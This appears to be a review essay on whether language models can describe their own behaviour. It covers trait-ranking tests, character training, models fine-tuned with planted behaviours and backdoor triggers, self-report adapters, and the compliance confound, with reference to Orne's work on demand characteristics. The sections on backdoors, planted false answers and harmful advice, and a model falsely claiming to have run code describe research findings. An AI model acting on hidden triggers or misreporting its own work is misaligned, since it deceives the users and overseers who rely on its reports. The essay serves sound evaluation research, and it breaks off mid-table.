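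Before this training, Qwen 2.5 7B tended to be methodical and formal, Llama 3.1 8B colloquial, and Gemma 3 4B excitable and enthusiastic. The average rank correlation between the three models' ratings was 0.44, where 1 would mean the same order, and it rose to 0.87 after training on the loving persona. The ratings also spread out, as the judge found some traits much more often than before and others much less often.

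The test also distinguished similar personas. The loving persona and one devoted to human flourishing both lowered the ratings of negative traits such as arrogance. The flourishing persona put more weight on ethics and less on sycophancy than the loving one, which was gentler and more contemplative.

The traits whose Elo ratings fell furthest tended to be opposites of the persona, even though the statements described only desired behaviour. Maiya and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the spirit of the statements. This pattern supports their conclusion, but the mere fact that some ratings fell does not, because in Elo every point that one trait gains is a point that another loses.

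### Three ways of asking for a choice

The researchers ran the test with all three wordings of the instruction ("would most like to adopt", "feels most like you" and a random pick) to see whether the effects of training were stable. They charted the traits that changed most under each wording but gave no statistic for how closely the results agreed, so it is unclear how stable the full rankings were.

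The random version could have been a useful control. A model that picked at random would give every trait a rating near 1000. If the same traits ranked highest under this wording as under "feels most like you", the ranking would probably depend little on how the model sees itself. It might instead reflect how easily the model can act out each trait, or how easily the judge can recognise it. Comparing the two wordings would therefore give better evidence about self-knowledge than either ranking alone.

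### Nine frontier models

Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, ran a slightly modified version of the test on nine recent models, with 10,256 trials each. To save money, they mostly used smaller versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested the older GPT-4o for comparison.

The models produced similar rankings. Across all 36 pairs of models the average rank correlation was 0.76, ranging from 0.64 for Qwen3 and Trinity-Mini to 0.91 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. "Structured" came first for six of the nine models and no lower than ninth for any of them. Every model had "foolish" and "sycophantic" among its bottom 15. The models disagreed most about traits in the middle of the list:

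| Average rank of the traits | Typical spread between models (standard deviation, in places) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 9.2 | structured, systematic, precise |
| 21–50 | 18.5 | technical, elaborate, confident |
| 51–100 | 22.5 | reflective, decisive, verbose |
| 101–144 | 15.7 | excitable, passionate, competitive |

Krishna and colleagues conclude that models' personalities differ in the middle of the list. Part of this pattern may be statistical noise. Each trait appeared in about 142 trials per model, so the win rate of a trait that wins half its matches has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, or roughly 30 Elo points. Where many traits have similar ratings, an error of that size can change a trait's rank by many places. Noise is a less likely explanation for the largest differences, such as those for "poetic", whose rank had a standard deviation of 37 places.

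All nine models favoured traits typical of an assistant, such as "precise", over creative ones, such as "playful". GPT-5.1's creative traits had an average rating of 757, and a trait with that rating should beat one rated 1000 only about 20% of the time. Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3 and Ministral had creative-trait ratings closer to 1000, so Krishna and colleagues call these models more creative. But a model's ratings could also be near 1000 because it expressed its chosen traits too faintly for the judge to recognise, since the judge's guesses would pull every rating towards the middle. The models that scored as more creative also had more tightly clustered ratings overall, which fits either explanation.

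Some traits changed rank sharply between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. "Poetic" fell from 29th to 124th, "patient" rose from 79th to 17th, and "structured" rose from ninth to first. The two models' rankings had an overall correlation of 0.83, and GPT-5.1's ranking was closer to that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from another company, than to GPT-4o's. Krishna and colleagues say the changes match OpenAI's own evaluations, in which sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. This outside evidence is useful but covers only one of the 144 traits.

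Krishna and colleagues deliberately didn't ask the models about themselves, so they had no self-descriptions to compare with the rankings. Researchers could also have each model order the same traits by how well each trait describes it. A close match alone wouldn't show self-specific knowledge. The models' rankings are so similar that a description of a typical assistant would fit most of them fairly well, so the generic-subject control would be essential.

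### Did the model really choose?

The judge sees only the model's reply, so the ratings alone can't show whether the model chose between the traits. A model trained to be loving might write gently whatever the prompt tells it to do, and a judge that has to pick between "gentle" and "demanding" would then pick "gentle". In that case the ranking would reflect the model's default manner rather than a choice, which might even make it more useful for studying default behaviour.

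A model could also pick whichever trait suits the request. A structured answer works for almost any factual question, while nostalgia is hard to express in an answer about a spreadsheet formula. *How Deployment Context Reshapes Model-Level Preferences and Values* reports over 1.2 million pairwise decisions by five models in five settings. The models' preferences changed systematically with the setting, and even the neutral setting produced a distinct set of preferences instead of an average of the others. The changes were concentrated in subjective decisions, such as trade-offs between harms, so they may not carry over to conversational manner. Krishna and colleagues warn that their results come from single replies and that a model's personality can change during a conversation.

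Some traits are also easier to detect than others. Suppose a model chooses "structured" and "tentative" equally often, but the judge recognises a structured reply 90% of the time and a tentative one only 60% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) "Structured" then wins

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65%

of the matches, which corresponds to a lead of about 108 Elo points without any preference on the model's part.

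Differences between models are more trustworthy than the order of traits within one model. If a second model chose "structured" 70% of the time, the same judge would award "structured" 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75% of the matches. The judge would understate the difference between the models but get its direction right, provided it read both models' replies equally well. For the same reason, the fall of "poetic" between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 is stronger evidence than the finding that all nine models rank "structured" highly. A judge that consistently favoured structured text would make the models look more alike than they are.

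Neither paper reports a direct check on how easy each trait is to perform and detect. Researchers could check this by assigning a model a single trait with a persona prompt and having the judge choose between that trait and another. If the judge often missed a trait, researchers would need to correct for this before treating a low rating as a sign of dislike.

### One judge for both studies

GLM 4.5 Air was the judge in both studies. Maiya and colleagues had also used it to write the answers that their models learned to imitate, so it was judging text modelled on its own. They acknowledge that model-based judging may introduce bias and circularity, and recommend using human raters and repeating the evaluation with other judges.

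Krishna and colleagues chose GLM 4.5 Air because they regarded it as a base model (one without post-training) and expected it to be less biased. They also left other GLM models out of the test, since judges can favour text like their own. These precautions don't remove any associations the judge learned in pretraining, such as one between bullet points and a methodical character.

A repeat with other judges might look like *PERSONA* (2026), in which judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored the same replies for how strongly they expressed a trait. Their scores largely agreed, which is encouraging, but the judges were told which trait to look for, and judges can share a bias, such as the one towards longer replies in Contreras's study.

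### Behaviour without trait names in the prompt

Even with a perfect judge, the test would only show what a model does when it has to choose between two traits. A model that is never sarcastic or nostalgic by default still has to pick one if the prompt offers only those. *STONIC* (2026) compares ratings of single responses, choices between pairs and free answers, and warns that these methods can produce different profiles of the same model's values. A pattern in pairwise choices therefore doesn't establish the same pattern in free answers.

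*Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures personality differences in ordinary replies, with no trait named in the prompt. For example, when asked what HTTP stands for, the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o used more bold text and emojis than the version sold to developers. Krishna and colleagues didn't compare their rankings with ordinary replies in this way.

Character training changed the models' default behaviour as well as their choices between traits. Maiya and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of the 11 personas had produced a reply, then told the models to drop any role-play and answer naturally. Models that had a persona only in their system prompt often went back to sounding like a standard assistant, while the character-trained models were much more likely to stay recognisable.

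An anonymous preprint, *Side Effects of Character Training*, tested the trained Qwen models on moral dilemmas. The models replied without being given a description of the trait, and several judge models compared the replies. Training raised the score for the intended trait by an average of 156 points, on a differently calculated Elo scale. It also changed other traits. The model trained to be sarcastic scored higher for malice than the model trained to be malicious (gains of 140 and 115 points). "Malicious" isn't among the 144 traits in the choice test, so that test could not have measured this effect directly.

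The preprint also combined three trained characters (loving, sarcastic and malicious) with prompts for the same three. Training accounted for 78.5% of the variation in scores and the prompt for 21.5%. For malice, however, the prompt accounted for more than half of the variation, and a loving prompt removed most of the malicious model's trained behaviour. An instruction can therefore hide a trained trait, which is a reason for caution about any ranking that researchers collect from a model under instruction.

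The trained characters were also much weaker outside chat. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* repeated the classifier test on ten of the personas and measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often it is right, and has a maximum of 1. Scores were 0.86 to 0.94 for chat replies, but 0.29 to 0.55 for emails the same models wrote while carrying out tasks with software tools. Guessing would score about 0.09. The experiment didn't include emails written in ordinary chat, so the lower scores could be due to the email format as much as the task.

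## What do tests on models with a deliberately trained behaviour show?

Researchers who study an ordinary model have to measure its habits before they can check how it describes them, and any mismatch could come from a poor measurement. Deliberately training a behaviour into the model makes this easier. If researchers have trained a model to prefer risky bets, and confirmed that it does, then the self-description "I am cautious" is wrong. They can also train a second copy to do the opposite. Any consistent difference between the two copies' self-descriptions must then come from the training.

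### Models that described what they had learned

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on 500 multiple-choice questions, such as whether to take a guaranteed $50 or a 50% probability of winning $100. In one set of training examples, the answer was always the riskier option. The other set had the same questions with the answers reversed. The examples never described the behaviour or included terms such as "risk" or "risk-seeking".

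The researchers then asked each GPT-4o model to describe its attitude to risk in one word. The model trained on risky choices answered "bold" 54% of the time, and its other answers included "aggressive" and "reckless". The model trained on safe choices always answered "cautious". Without this training, GPT-4o's most common answers were "balanced" (34%) and "cautious" (29%).

In a less direct question, the model was told that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse agents in French, and was then asked what photosynthesis is. To pick the right language, the model had to use its own attitude to risk without being asked about it. Across seven kinds of question, including this one, models trained on risky choices consistently gave more risk-seeking answers than models trained on safe ones.

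Betley, Bao and colleagues report similar results in a summary of a longer version of the study. Models that they had trained to write insecure code described their code as insecure. The researchers also trained models to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model steers a conversation so that the user says a secret word. On some questions, the models' self-descriptions were only slightly better than those of the comparison models.

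The descriptions weren't entirely specific to the model. When Betley and colleagues asked how risk-seeking "my friend Lucy" was, the model trained on risky choices tended to call her risk-seeking too, though less strongly than it did itself. The model had therefore partly learned a general association with risk, which a generic-subject control should detect. The researchers then added training questions about six other people, with the answers that GPT-4o would normally give. After this, the model still described itself as risk-seeking but almost stopped describing other people that way, even those who were not in the training data.

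A reader of the online summary suggested that training on risky choices makes the model write as a risk-taking character would, and such characters call themselves risk-takers. One of the researchers replied that the game Make Me Say is rare in ordinary text and very unlike a preference for risk. The reader answered that a character who wants someone to say something is not unusual. If the reader is right, the self-descriptions are still accurate, but models should describe a trained behaviour less well when no familiar character has it.

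### How little training is needed

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change that produces these self-descriptions. They used low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. With the smallest possible adapter, the output of one part of the network becomes

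output = Wx + s(a · x)b,

where W is the original weights, x is the input, s is a fixed scale, and a and b are lists of numbers learned in training. Since a · x is a single number, the adapter can only push the output along the direction b, by an amount that depends on the input.

An adapter of this kind in a single layer was enough. After training on insecure code, 85% of a Qwen model's answers described its code correctly, compared with 82% for a much larger adapter across all layers. In Make Me Say, the single-layer adapter did somewhat worse than the larger one (66% against 72% when the secret word was "ring"). These results are for the layer that worked best, so they may slightly overstate how well a single-layer adapter works.

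Steering could also replace the adapter. The researchers trained a single direction to make the answers in the fine-tuning data more likely. When they added it to the original model's activations, 87% of the model's answers described its code as insecure. The directions for risky choices and insecure code were unrelated, and swapping one for the other produced the right self-description only 10% to 22% of the time. There was no sign of a general self-knowledge mechanism for both behaviours.

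A likely explanation is that one simple change to the activations affects both what the model does and how it describes itself. The description would then be accurate without the model having to observe its own behaviour. The evidence for this is incomplete, because Bozoukov and colleagues scored the self-descriptions but not the choices or the code.

### Behaviours with a hidden trigger

A planted behaviour can also depend on a trigger, such as a particular phrase in the prompt. Security researchers call this a backdoor. Betley and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to ask models with backdoors whether their behaviour depended on an unusual feature of the prompt. For comparison, they fine-tuned other models on the same data but with no link between the trigger and the behaviour. In four of five settings, the models with backdoors were significantly more likely to say they had one.

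These models also tended to pick the right trigger from several options, but they couldn't name it when asked an open question, such as which prompt would make them produce malicious code. The researchers suspect the reversal curse, in which models that learn a fact in one order tend to fail to recall it in the other. The training examples present the trigger before the behaviour, while the question gives the behaviour and asks for the trigger. Models could name their triggers when training included some examples in reverse order, which supports this explanation.

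Later work found that the problem extends to the behaviour itself. Kutsyk and Zieliński cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning often acts like a constant push on the activations, and that models are much worse at describing behaviours confined to narrow triggers. These findings are consistent, because a constant push is still present when someone asks the model about itself, while a push that depends on a trigger is absent when the question doesn't contain the trigger.

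### Adapters that make a model report its behaviour

Developers can train an adapter to make a model describe what it has learned. Introspection Adapters, an earlier method, trains one adapter on many models with known planted behaviours and then attaches it to a new model. Kutsyk and Zieliński compared it with their own method, the Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR), which trains a separate adapter for each model using that model's fine-tuning data. They tested both methods on versions of Qwen3-14B with seven planted behaviours and on a control with none.

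The researchers asked each model 100 general questions about itself, five times each, and a judge model decided whether each reply described the planted behaviour. A question counted as a success if at least one of its five replies did. This measure is generous. If each reply had an independent 20% chance of describing the behaviour, the success rate would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Six raters, including two language models, later checked a sample of the judge's decisions. The last two columns below show the share of individual replies that described the behaviour, corrected using these ratings.

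| Planted behaviour and when it appears | Earlier method, questions with a true report | Earlier method, true replies (corrected) | SAR, true replies (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in French after a rare marker | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| Adds French phrases after a French cue | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Writes like a computer terminal after a personal aside | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Phrases answers as requests for cooperation in word-counting tasks | Near 0 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
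| Gives false answers under certain system prompts | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Gives harmful advice on sea-related topics | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Brings up German nationalism and history | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The corrected numbers are rough because each is based on only about seven replies of each kind. They can exceed the uncorrected ones because the raters sometimes accepted replies that the judge had rejected. For the requests for cooperation, raters agreed with the judge in only 3 of 29 ratings of replies it had called true, so the reported average success rate of 0.66 for SAR is probably too high.

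The earlier method's two perfect scores also need some caution. Both behaviours may have been in the data used to train its adapter, although Kutsyk and Zieliński couldn't confirm this. When they planted the French phrases again with different fine-tuning settings, the method's score fell from 1.00 to 0.10.

For the two behaviours that the earlier method missed completely, at least 99% of replies confidently described some other behaviour that the model didn't have. Across all eight models, the judge found such false reports in 59% of replies with the earlier method and 29% with SAR. The raters' decisions suggest a smaller improvement, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. On the control, where the right answer was that the model gives thorough replies, the earlier method's adapter made the model's self-description worse, lowering its success rate from 0.55 with no adapter to 0.36.

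Even when a model reported its behaviour accurately, it usually got the trigger wrong or left it out. It might correctly say that it switches to French but give the wrong trigger, such as a user greeting it in Spanish. The researchers counted such a reply as correct because they scored only the behaviour.

SAR uses the model's fine-tuning data, so its reports could simply repeat what is in that data. To check, Kutsyk and Zieliński trained adapters for five stages in the training of a French-switching model. They measured how well the model had learned the behaviour as

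strength = mean French score with the marker − mean French score without it,

where the score runs from 0 for no French to 1 for certain French. At strengths of 0.26 or below, at most 8% of questions produced a true report. At 0.70 and above, more than half did. The adapter therefore depends on what the model has learned as well as on the data.

This still doesn't show that the model could have described the behaviour unaided. The adapter's training pushes activations towards the behaviour and teaches the model to continue leading openings such as "Yes. A quirk worth flagging is that every so often I". Without an adapter, the models with the last three behaviours in the table produced no correct reports.

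### Mentioning a behaviour and enacting it

Kutsyk and Zieliński built the direction for a planted behaviour by recording the model's activations just before it began its reply, then subtracting the average for neutral prompts from the average for its fine-tuning prompts. At that point, a model that has seen the French marker is about to answer in French. The direction doesn't distinguish discussing French from using it, so pushing the model hard along it can simply make the model speak French.

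In one experiment, strong steering made 99.8% of replies predominantly French. One of the replies was a denial, in French, that the model had any unusual characteristics. Researchers would reach opposite conclusions about whether the model had the planted behaviour depending on whether they looked only at the reply's meaning or only at its language.

To separate mentioning from enacting, the researchers used 168 matched pairs of replies, combining 14 attributes (five languages other than French, six styles and three personas) with 12 everyday questions. In one pair, which answers why the Moon looks bright at night, the mentioning reply begins "In Spanish culture" and explains in English that the Moon reflects sunlight, while the enacting reply gives the same explanation in Spanish. Both replies in a pair have the same system prompt and content, so most of what they share should cancel when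 the researchers subtract the enacting average from the mentioning average. The result is a direction that runs from enacting to mentioning.

SAR's training applies a penalty whenever the activations fall too far from the "mentioning" side. With a strong push towards the French behaviour, the penalty reduced French replies from 12 in 500 to 1 in 500 and raised correct English reports from 1.4% to 30.6%. At the milder strength the researchers normally used, few replies were in French even without the penalty, but removing it still cut correct reports from 16.6% to 5.2%.

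Adding the same correction to the steered model helped much less. It reduced French replies to 1.8%, but only 0.4% of replies were correct reports in English, so stopping a model from performing a behaviour doesn't by itself make the model describe it.

The pairs also capture a narrower distinction than the one between mentioning a behaviour and enacting it. The "mention" reply about the Moon refers to Spanish culture but doesn't describe anyone's habit of speaking Spanish, and all the "enact" replies change the surface of the text. The direction may therefore mostly separate plain English from other styles. That is enough to separate speaking French from talking about it, but a lie in plain English looks much like any other sentence, so the direction may not separate lying from talking about lying.

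### Can an instruction reproduce the effects of training?

If a prompt can produce the same behaviour as training, it's impossible to tell from the behaviour alone which of them caused it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They fine-tuned ten open models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. All the reactions in a training set expressed one belief about the self: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. They use "belief" to mean a pattern of responses and make no claim about experience.

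The training affected tasks unrelated to the events. Models trained on the "incapable" reactions favoured "I don't know" more than models trained on the "capable" ones, even on factual questions that both answered correctly when that option was missing. On those questions, the "incapable" models gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times the probability that the "capable" models gave it.

The researchers then tried to produce the same effects in models without that training, using a one-sentence statement of the belief, a persona description of 58 to 84 words, or that description with examples from the training data. The table shows the probability that each model's "incapable" version gave to "I don't know" minus the probability that its "capable" version gave, in percentage points.

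| Model | Training | One sentence | Persona description | Persona and 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.8 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 11.9 | 7.0 | 13.4 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4.8 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 4.4 |

Across four tasks and four models, Wu and colleagues count 14 of 16 effects as reproduced by a prompt. The two exceptions, both in Qwen3 8B, were answering "I don't know" and stopping after being told that an answer was wrong. A prompt could reproduce an effect without matching its size. On giving up on hard problems, training produced differences of 10 to 21 points, while the single-sentence prompt produced 21 to 34. Prompts can therefore exaggerate a planted trait as well as understate it. Adding examples to the persona description didn't consistently bring the effect closer to the trained one.

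The researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to a set of prepared replies, so the results may not carry over to answers the models write themselves.

Training and prompting with a persona description also differed in a questionnaire of 96 everyday situations, in which the model had to choose among six replies, one for each belief. Both made models choose the reply matching the intended belief more often. Wu and colleagues then controlled for how closely each reply resembled the training text and the wording typical of the belief. After that, training still had an effect specific to the trained belief (coefficient 0.51, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.78), while the effect of the persona description fell from 0.28 to 0.02 (−0.11 to 0.15). The persona description may have worked mainly by making models favour replies with similar wording. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers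 added the control after seeing the main results, so it needs repeating.

A trained belief also persists without the prompt used in training. The models learned the reactions while playing an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. When the researchers removed that role or told the models to be helpful assistants, 44% to 88% of the effect on the questionnaire remained.

The models' answers to standard self-report scales were less informative. Scores shifted towards a more negative self-image after training on negative beliefs and a more positive one after training on positive beliefs, but the scales for self-esteem, loneliness and self-efficacy didn't reliably show which belief the researchers had trained into the model. For example, a model trained to respond as if it were incapable may describe itself negatively without identifying competence as the problem.

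### What carries over to ordinary models

Deliberately trained behaviours are probably easier to describe than ordinary habits. Each comes from a short, consistent round of training, and researchers can compare the model before and after. An assistant's tendency to hedge developed alongside many other habits, and there is no copy of the assistant that differs only in how much it hedges. After training on 500 risky choices, a model may be able to describe itself as "bold" and still have little to say about its hedging that wouldn't apply to any assistant.

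A version of this problem arose in a model that Kutsyk and Zieliński had trained to name former German cities. After the training, traces of German content appeared in its activations even on neutral prompts. Subtracting the activations on neutral prompts removed part of the signal they wanted, so they subtracted those of the model before fine-tuning instead. A habit that is always present, such as hedging, would be even harder to isolate this way, because the model before post-training differs from the finished assistant in many ways besides hedging.

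Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test for hidden behaviours without using self-descriptions. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a behaviour but let only a small, random share of the weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some situations should need less training to show it everywhere. Their measure is

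recovered share = behaviour score with few trainable weights / behaviour score with all of them.

The method separated models with planted behaviours from matching models without them. It also worked for two behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma 3 27B sometimes writes as if distressed in long conversations, and Qwen3.6 35B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. When only 5% of an adapter's weights could change, Qwen recovered 0.64 of the false claims about code, but none of the angry outbursts or recommendations of hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had failed to find in it.

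Kane and colleagues knew about both behaviours from earlier work, and researchers must suspect a behaviour before they can use the method to test for it. Slow learning also doesn't prove that a behaviour is absent. A model that they had trained to leave tasks unfinished was slow to learn even that behaviour when few weights could change. But the method could help to check self-descriptions in ordinary models. Suppose a model says it never claims to have run code that it hasn't run. If it then learns to make such claims much faster than it learns comparable behaviours, that is evidence against its denial.

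## How can obeying an instruction be mistaken for self-knowledge?

Suppose a model describes itself as sycophantic, and a researcher then tells it to act that way. Even a model that hardly ever gives in to users by default could obey by giving in constantly, which would seem to confirm its inaccurate description of itself.

This is the compliance confound, and a ratio makes it exact. A result supports the claim that a model knows itself only if that result is more likely when the claim is true than when the model merely follows instructions:

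strength of evidence = P(result if the model knows itself) / P(result if it only follows instructions).

Suppose a model with self-knowledge and a model that only obeys each have a 95% chance of giving in constantly when told to. The ratio of those probabilities is 1, so the result is no evidence of self-knowledge. A good control tests for something that obedience alone is unlikely to produce, which lowers the second probability.

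Instructions also change self-descriptions. Persona prompts can change a model's questionnaire answers more than its behaviour, and a model with assigned preferences can describe them well enough for another model to adopt them. A model's self-description may therefore match its behaviour only because both follow the same prompt.

Mixing default and instructed results can hide this problem. For example, two hypothetical models might both rate their hedging at 3 out of 5 under a neutral prompt, although one produces 4 hedges per 100 words and the other only 1. When instructed to hedge heavily, both rate themselves 5 and produce 8 hedges per 100 words. The correlation between self-ratings and behaviour across the four results is 0.93, which looks excellent. But both models gave the same rating under the neutral prompt, so their ratings don't show which one hedges more by default.

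### Two models with different defaults

The model with 4 hedges per 100 words, from the earlier worked example, is the frequent hedger, and the other is the rare hedger. The table shows what each might do under two instructions.

| Prompt | Frequent hedger | Rare hedger |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 | 1 |
| "Hedge heavily." | 8 | 8 |
| "Hedge twice as much as you normally do", if each model tracks its own default | 8 | 2 |
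| "Hedge twice as much as you normally do", if neither model does | about 6 | about 6 |

Both models reach 8 when told to "hedge heavily", which shows only that they know what the words mean. Doubling their usual amount is harder because the right result depends on each model's default. A model with no information about its default might hedge somewhat more than it expects an assistant to. If both models did this, they would end up at about the same figure.

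The frequent hedger should produce 8 under either instruction, so a researcher who tested only that model might learn very little. The rare hedger is more informative because its right answer, 2, is far from what "hedge heavily" produces.

If the instruction instead added 3 hedges per 100 words to each model's default, the counts would be 7 and 4. The defaults would still affect the results, but neither model would have doubled its hedging. Researchers should therefore divide each model's instructed count by its default count and check whether both ratios are close to 2.

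Even a perfect 8 and 2 wouldn't show that the models can describe their hedging accurately. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To simplify, treat each word as a separate choice, let p be the default probability that it is a hedge, and suppose the instruction doubles the odds of a hedge each time. The new probability is

new p = 2p / (1 + p).

For the frequent hedger, p rises from 0.04 to about 0.077, and for the rare hedger, from 0.01 to about 0.020. That is 7.7 and 2.0 hedges per 100 words, so both models pass almost perfectly. The same fixed change produced both results, and neither model needed a record of how often it normally hedges, just as a volume knob can double a sound without measuring it.

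Passing this test therefore shows only that a model can control how much it hedges. To test whether the models can describe their hedging, researchers would have to ask each one, in a new conversation with a neutral prompt, how many hedges it writes per 100 words. Answers near 4 and 1 would be accurate, while two answers of 3 would mean that the models can adjust their hedging without being able to say how much they hedge. Similarly, most of us can speak more quietly than usual but couldn't give our usual volume in decibels. Even accurate answers would count as self-specific knowledge only after the generic-subject control.

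### Participants who try to help

Psychologists have faced a similar problem with human participants. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) argued that participants often try to work out what the researcher hopes to find, and then behave in a way that supports it. He called the cues that reveal the hypothesis the "demand characteristics" of the experiment. They include rumours, the researcher's manner and the procedure itself. For example, if participants take the same test before and after a treatment, they can easily guess that the researcher expects a change.

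Orne describes how far people will comply with an experimenter. Acquaintances who had agreed to do him a favour typically asked "Why?" when he told them to do five push-ups, whereas those who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment typically asked "Where?" In another test, a participant received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and after five and a half hours the experimenter gave up waiting for the participant to stop. People tended to continue for hours even when a card told them to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces. When asked afterwards, they saw a purpose in the task, such as testing their endurance.

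These were informal trials with three or four people in each group, so they show how far compliance can go, but not how common it is. There is good reason to expect similar compliance from chat assistants, because developers train them to follow instructions. A prompt that names the trait being tested is also a much more obvious cue than most of those Orne had in mind.

One of Orne's remedies was to describe the whole procedure to people who hadn't been through it and ask them to respond as though they had. If their answers match those of the real participants, expectations could explain the result. Researchers could do the same with models by showing an instructed-behaviour test to a model that hasn't taken it and asking it to predict the results. Orne calls this method an approximation rather than a proof, because a correct guess about an experiment doesn't show that guessing produced the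 original result.

### Real and simulated hypnosis

Orne's best-known control came from his work on hypnosis, where it is hard to tell whether people are in an unusual state or acting as they think hypnotised people should. In *The nature of hypnosis*, Orne (1959) repeated an experiment that seemed to show that feeling poor makes coins look larger. The original researchers had hypnotised people, given them false life histories as rich or poor people, and asked them to judge coin sizes. Orne, acting as the hypnotist, ran the procedure with seven hypnotised students and eleven who were pretending, without knowing which were which.

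Both groups gave the largest estimates when "poor" and the smallest when "rich", and their results were almost indistinguishable. The students' guesses about the experiment also predicted what they did. Two judges who hadn't seen the size estimates read interviews with the students and decided which result each student thought Orne wanted. Twelve students had judged the coins significantly larger when "poor", and both judges concluded that all twelve had thought this was the hypothesis. Of the five who showed no significant difference, at least one judge thought that four had missed the point of the experiment.

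The hypnotised students denied that Orne's expectations had affected them, which he took to mean that they weren't aware of the influence. Asking a model whether it was only following the prompt may be similarly unreliable, because its answer would be another self-description that needs checking.

Orne rejects the inference that hypnosis is just acting because people can fake it. One person's ability to fake a behaviour doesn't make it fake in another. In his informal tests of pain, students pretending to be hypnotised tolerated electric shocks at least as well as hypnotised students and flinched less. But the two groups later gave different accounts of how much pain they had felt, which suggests that their experiences differed.

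*The simulation of hypnosis* (Orne, 1971) explains how to run such a comparison and what it can show. The simulators must be people who have repeatedly tried in earnest to enter hypnosis and failed, because someone who is easily hypnotised might enter it while pretending. They are told that the hypnotist doesn't know who is simulating, and this must be true, because when the hypnotist did know, simulators gave half-hearted performances and kept asking whether they were doing all right.

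If the simulators behave like the hypnotised group, the procedure gave them enough cues to work out what to do, and people can produce the behaviour without hypnosis. The experiment then can't show whether cues or hypnosis produced the hypnotised group's behaviour. If the groups differ, hypnosis may be responsible, but researchers must first rule out the instruction to simulate and the simulators' inability to enter hypnosis as causes.

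Differences are most informative when the hypnotised group does something that the simulators didn't think to do. In one experiment Orne describes, hypnotised people received a suggestion to run their hands through their hair whenever they heard the word "experiment" over the next 48 hours. A secretary later tested them outside the experiment. The most hypnotisable people responded as readily as they had with the hypnotist present. All the simulators responded in front of the hypnotist, but none did so on both days in his absence. This suggests that participants didn't see the secretary as part of the study, so a wish to please the researcher doesn't explain the hypnotised group's behaviour well.

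A version of Orne's test for language models would compare a model that has a trait by default with one that lacks the trait but is prompted to act as if it had it. Researchers can use two copies of the same model and train the trait into only one, which avoids Orne's problem of comparing different kinds of people. Wu and colleagues' study of trained beliefs came close to this design, and prompts reproduced most of the effects of training. By Orne's reasoning, this shows that those measurements can't distinguish the effects of training from obedience to a prompt, not that the trained models were merely playing a role. The two effects that prompts failed to reproduce deserve more attention.

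### People told to fake a questionnaire

Hiring researchers use a simpler design, asking some people to answer a personality questionnaire honestly and others to "fake good", or make themselves look as desirable as possible. Rosse, writing about personality tests for job applicants, cites a 1995 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) which found that faking can raise scores by nearly half a standard deviation. In a normal distribution, that would move an average person to about the 69th percentile.

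This design shows that people can change their scores when they want to. It doesn't show how much applicants actually do so, which Rosse describes as less clear. Similarly, a prompt that makes a model rate itself as more agreeable shows that the questionnaire is easy to influence, but not that the model's default answers are dishonest.

Higher scores also don't necessarily make a questionnaire useless, because a uniform rise leaves people in the same order. A better test is whether the scores still predict anything. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues examined this in 80 pairs of samples in *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*. In each pair, one sample answered honestly and the other had a motive to look good, either because researchers had told them to fake or because they were applying for a job. An equivalent study of models could have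 several of them answer a questionnaire under a neutral prompt and under a "fake good" prompt, then compare how well each set of answers predicts default behaviour. If both sets predicted it equally badly, telling models to answer honestly would be unlikely to improve the predictions.

### A tool that promised relief

A model's self-description can also change when the prompt doesn't tell it to change. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested whether models' reports about their own state stay the same when only the surrounding wording changes. Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new error message. At each step, they also had to describe their state in a few words and rate their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Szeider treats these ratings purely as outputs and does not claim that the models felt anything.

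The models could also use a second tool, which the paper's abstract describes as one that "clears internal buffers and restores equilibrium". The models read a slightly different description, which said that the tool would reset their processing to "baseline" and recommended it if they noticed "elevated processing strain". The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. None of the study's 200 runs succeeded at the task.

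Ratings of strain fell by an average of 1.17 points from the step when a model used this tool to the next. In control runs, the models had a tool that only checked the system's status. The last column of the table shows the results when the system prompt told models to rate only their progress on the task and to treat words such as "strain" and "baseline" as cosmetic.

| Model | Change after the relief tool | Change after the status tool | Change after the relief tool, when told to ignore the wording |
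|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | The model never used the tool |
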